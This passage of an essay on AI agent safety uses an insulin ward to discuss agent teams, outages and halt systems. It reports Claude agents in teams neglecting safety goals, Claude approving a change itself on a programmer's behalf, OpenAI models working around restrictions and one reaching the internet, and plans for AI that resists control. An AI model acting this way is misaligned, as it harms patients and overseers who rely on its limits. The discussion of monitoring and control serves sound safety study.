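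The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 patients, which brought the average cost to at least $1,445 per patient. The agents could not meet both goals and had to choose how much of each to give up.

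In a second job, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and avoiding misinformation meant getting fewer views. The table shows how far the teams' safety scores fell below a single agent's.

| Model | Sepsis cases caught | Recommended articles free of misinformation |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 59 points lower | 3 points lower |
| Opus 4.7 | 36 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
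| Opus 4.6 | 35 points lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 1 point lower | 12–17 points lower |
| Opus 4.1 | 5 points lower | 12–17 points lower |

A 59-point drop means missing 16 or 17 more of the 28 sepsis patients. Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had the largest gap on one job and the smallest on the other. So a hospital can't predict how a team will behave from tests of a single agent, or even from tests of the same team on a different job.

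In the sepsis job, teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, to notice that it was missing patients, and to try to fix it if they did notice. Srinivasan and colleagues call this diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on why bystanders fail to help in emergencies. A single agent's average advantage shrank from 24 points to about 4 once they accounted for these three behaviours. The link was weaker in the news job. The AI that looked for these behaviours in the transcripts was given each program's results, which could have influenced its findings even though it had to support each one with a quotation.

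These agents improvised too little. Each stuck to its own part of the program even when the program as a whole was failing, unlike the hospital secretary who phoned doctors about unusual plans for blood thinners. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that sticking to an assignment is often sensible, because agents that do things they weren't asked to do can also cause harm.

The most reliable remedy was to have the project manager write down the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one programmer the safety lead, with permission to change any file. This brought the teams close to single-agent scores in nearly every case. Letting the agents chat or review one another's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems. In the sepsis job, telling every programmer that it was personally responsible for safety did not close the gap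 either.

The safety lead had no more to lose than the other agents, so a clear duty and the power to act on it seem to have been enough to change its behaviour. The study used only Claude, so this may not hold for other companies' models. It also did not test whether agents running on different models would catch more of one another's mistakes.

### Coordinating when plans change

Woods is more concerned with what agents do when events disrupt their work. In his December 2025 slides, he argues that developers must design agents to coordinate with people and with each other during disruptions. He says the industry is "racing toward safety and systems engineering malpractice". He also says that the warning he and Dekker gave about strong automation with a false picture of the world applies to AI agents. He adds that one fault can spread through connected systems, as it did in the Amazon outage.

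Woods proposes five directions for this work, which the table applies to the ward.

| Direction | On the ward |
|---|---|
| Study how automation helped and hindered in past incidents | Trace what each agent did on the day of a late lunch |
| Help people change which agents are running and what each controls | The nurse takes over dosing but leaves the agent in touch with the kitchen |
| Show what agents will do next | The screen shows "insulin 12:15, lunch 1:30" |
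| Adapt before anyone runs out of capacity | The agent holds back routine messages when nurses are nearly overloaded |
| Test how well people and agents coordinate when events interrupt them | Testers delay lunch, then watch whether doses get back on schedule |

The display in the third row would be especially useful because a nurse could spot the mismatch before the pump started. But Woods says such displays exist only as custom examples, without tools for building them at scale. His evidence comes mostly from older automation, such as flight systems. It strongly supports his account of the problem, but doesn't show that these five measures would make AI agents safer.

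Reed says coordination requires team members to be able to find out what a colleague is paying attention to, redirect them to something more urgent, and predict what they will do. He says automation allows none of this, which is too strong for current AI agents, since a user can interrupt one and ask what it is doing. However, instructions can get lost when one agent hands work to another. In one of Reed's cases, a programmer told Claude to check before changing a phrase. Claude passed the job to a second agent and then approved the change itself, on the programmer's behalf.

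### Does AI slow down recovery from outages?

The published summary of Reed's talk warns that relying too heavily on AI can double recovery times. The claim rests on a single outage. A company was running two versions of a service, one written in Java and the other in Go, and the Go version mishandled an unusual case. The engineers knew little Go, and the person who had written the service had left. They had an AI translate the relevant Java code.

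The new code caused a second incident. Nobody had asked the AI to write tests for the code, and the engineers struggled to review it because they barely knew the language. Reed estimates that using AI made the outage two to three times longer, but he says he can't prove it. Without AI, the same engineers would have had to write the Go code themselves or find someone who could, which might also have taken days.

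Reed's cases come partly from engineers who meet to swap stories about incidents, and they may be more likely to share dramatic failures than routine successes. Even if his estimate is right, AI could save time overall. Suppose outages normally take an hour to fix. With AI, nine out of ten take 40 minutes, but the tenth takes three hours because the AI's code breaks something else. The average still falls to 54 minutes. A company could test this by running simulated outages, allowing AI in a random half of them, and comparing the average and worst repair times.

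Reed wants engineers to tell the person coordinating the response when they use AI, though he isn't against using it. He thinks that in the Go outage, the coordinator would then have looked for someone who knew the language. Telling the coordinator takes almost no effort, and it could help even if AI usually speeds up recovery.

The growing use of agents could also move software companies closer to Rasmussen's safety boundary. The abstract of a November 2026 talk at QCon San Francisco says AI is speeding up this drift. In an accompanying interview, the speaker describes pressure to make agents cheaper, give them more work and handle many more code changes.

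### Removing the dangerous options

Kroll and colleagues take the opposite approach to Woods. Like Leveson, whose work they build on, they would rather design hazards out, which means leaving an agent fewer dangerous things to do. Dobbe also drew on Leveson in applying system safety to AI. Kroll and colleagues argue that better accuracy scores, alignment training and filters cannot establish that the whole system is safe, because they improve only the model, which is one component.

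Designers may imagine fewer behaviours than the real system is capable of. Freedom to improvise makes this problem worse, because an agent that can combine ten commands in any order can do far more than its designers could check. Removing the most dangerous command prevents every sequence that uses it, including the ones nobody thought of.

However, Kroll and colleagues also reject the idea of AI as a disaster in itself, and consider such fears a distraction from how real systems cause harm. This seems too dismissive, because OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* reports that the company's models have worked around restrictions during internal tests. A hospital therefore has to consider what an agent might do on its own initiative as well as how staff might misuse it.

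Restrictions also prevent some useful adjustments. For example, an agent that can't postpone a dose can't help when lunch is late. The hospital can weigh this drawback separately for each action.

| Action | What the agent may do | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the kitchen when lunch will arrive | Act freely | An unnecessary question does little harm |
| Postpone a mealtime dose | Act alone for up to 30 minutes, and alert the nurse | The nurse can reverse the decision in time |
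| Start the pump | Act only after the nurse confirms | Nobody can take the insulin back out |
| Exceed the doctor's maximum dose | Nothing, because the pump blocks it | One mistake could kill the patient |

The hospital should also limit how many doses the agent can postpone at once. A 30-minute delay is safe for most patients, but a fault that delayed every dose in the building would leave the nurses with more alerts than they could handle.

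### Where three companies draw the line

AI companies face the same choice with agents whose future tasks they can't list. Three recent documents can be read as leaning towards different accounts of safety, though the companies don't present them that way.

Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models in September 2026. The magazine THE Journal reports in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that a model must fail at a task rather than work around the rules, and must accept being shut down. Microsoft AI's *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* also favours AI that works "within limits" over highly autonomous systems. This approach is closest to Safety-III, because the constraints always take priority over completing the task.

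Microsoft's rule would make an agent more predictable, but it is safe only if stopping is safe. Waymo's cars blocked traffic while they waited for help, and a dosing agent that stopped at lunchtime could leave patients without insulin. Designers who adopt the rule also have to decide what happens after the agent stops and who takes over. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training and planned for a revised version to guide its models from 2027.

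In *Claude's new constitution* (2026), Anthropic mostly explains the reasons for the behaviour it wants instead of listing rules. This resembles guided adaptability, in which people who understand a plan's purpose can revise it when it doesn't fit. But Anthropic keeps firm rules for some high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, it wants Claude generally to put safety first, which means not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety-II starts by assuming that people share the organisation's goals, and Anthropic doubts that it can assume this of current models.

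The results from agent teams are a reason for caution about this approach. Srinivasan and colleagues treat the constitution as the stated aim of alignment for the models they tested, but in teams those models often neglected safety goals that they gave more weight to when working alone.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes several layers of defence, much like the slices in Reason's Swiss cheese model. A Japanese news article, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), gives the details. The layers are training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring what it does. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring because it does not think alignment alone can yet prevent harm. Once staff start using a model for real work, it can reach the internet and the company's code,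 so OpenAI depends more on the model's own behaviour. A model has to pass a safety review before each move to wider use.

As with the nurse and the dosing software, the layers protect less if they fail together. A model that writes down its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that cheats without writing it down. If the models most likely to cheat were also the least likely to write down their intention, training and monitoring would fail on the same models.

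OpenAI also wants safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a risk is under control. Leveson likewise wants managers to base their safety arguments on the design. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* describes safety cases as an aspiration and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability.

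OpenAI's clearest Safety-III measure is a way to stop its research models. *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system goes down. The 35 seconds don't include the time someone takes to make the decision. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a research model gained limited internet access in September 2026, monitoring detected it within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later. The company stopped the job two and a half hours after that.

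OpenAI has run 10,000 agents together on a single mathematics problem. If each agent took one action every ten seconds, they would take 35,000 actions in 35 seconds and nine million in two and a half hours. Speeding up the decision to halt would therefore prevent far more actions than speeding up the switch. OpenAI could decide faster by agreeing in advance which alerts justify an immediate halt, and it now automatically stops a research job if monitoring finds that the model has reached the internet.

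### Planning for agents that nobody can stop

A halt system helps only while the agent runs on machines that its operator controls. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) plans for cases where the agent no longer runs on such machines and regaining control would be extremely costly. RAND, an American research institute, and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published earlier plans in 2025.

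Gruetzemacher recommends different responses for accidents and for AI systems that deliberately resist control. An accident might involve many agents competing for electricity or money faster than people can follow. Automatic circuit-breakers could interrupt the competition, just as stock exchanges halt trading when prices fall too fast. A system that resists would adapt to each response, so governments would need stronger measures in reserve, from isolating particular machines to shutting down networks or even power supplies. They would also have to remove the threat before switching anything back on.

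Officials might not know at first which kind of incident they are facing. Gruetzemacher mostly doesn't address detection, although a circuit-breaker has to detect trouble before it can act. A circuit-breaker can also cut off systems that are working properly, as Amazon's automatic safeguards did during its outage.

The more original part of the plan is to make shutdowns less harmful. Officials will hesitate to cut power or networks if people could die as a result, and the delay gives the AI more time. Gruetzemacher therefore wants governments to strengthen supplies of food, medicine and electricity in advance. This would also help in a storm or a cyberattack, so even people who think loss of control is unlikely have reason to support it.

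The RAND paper *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) focuses on smaller failures. Jackson borrows the idea of a "normal accident" from the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that some accidents are inevitable in complex systems whose parts are tightly linked. Agents make such systems more complex and faster, so Jackson expects accidents to become a regular consequence of using AI. Countries that handle these accidents well could then overtake countries that adopted advanced AI first.

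How soon a rival would overtake the leading country depends heavily on how much the leader loses to accidents. Suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AI and loses 95 to accidents. A rival starts five years later, with the same gains but 5% lower losses. The leader nets 5 units a year and the rival 9.75, so the rival's total catches up about ten years after the leader started. If the leader lost only 10 units a year, catching up would take about 900 years. Jackson's argument about competition is therefore strongest if accidents cancel most of the benefit of AI. The case for limiting the damage doesn't depend on this, because people would want fewer losses even if no country overtook another.

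Many of Jackson's measures are simple. Someone who lets an agent manage their money can keep some in a separate account that the agent can't access. A company can cap the number of orders an agent places per hour, so that a mistake doesn't turn one order into thousands. Data centres need a way to disconnect one customer's misbehaving AI without cutting off everyone else. Firms may underinvest in these measures because an accident at a careless partner could still hurt them, so Jackson suggests that they work together or that governments take the lead.

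Jackson also wants operators of essential services to keep a way of working without AI, even though maintaining it costs money. Bainbridge's argument about lost skills implies that this will only work if staff remember how to do it. On the insulin ward, nurses could work out the doses themselves at one lunch a month, with the agent switched off and a pharmacist checking their figures. If the agent started behaving strangely, the hospital could then turn it off at once and patients would still get their insulin.
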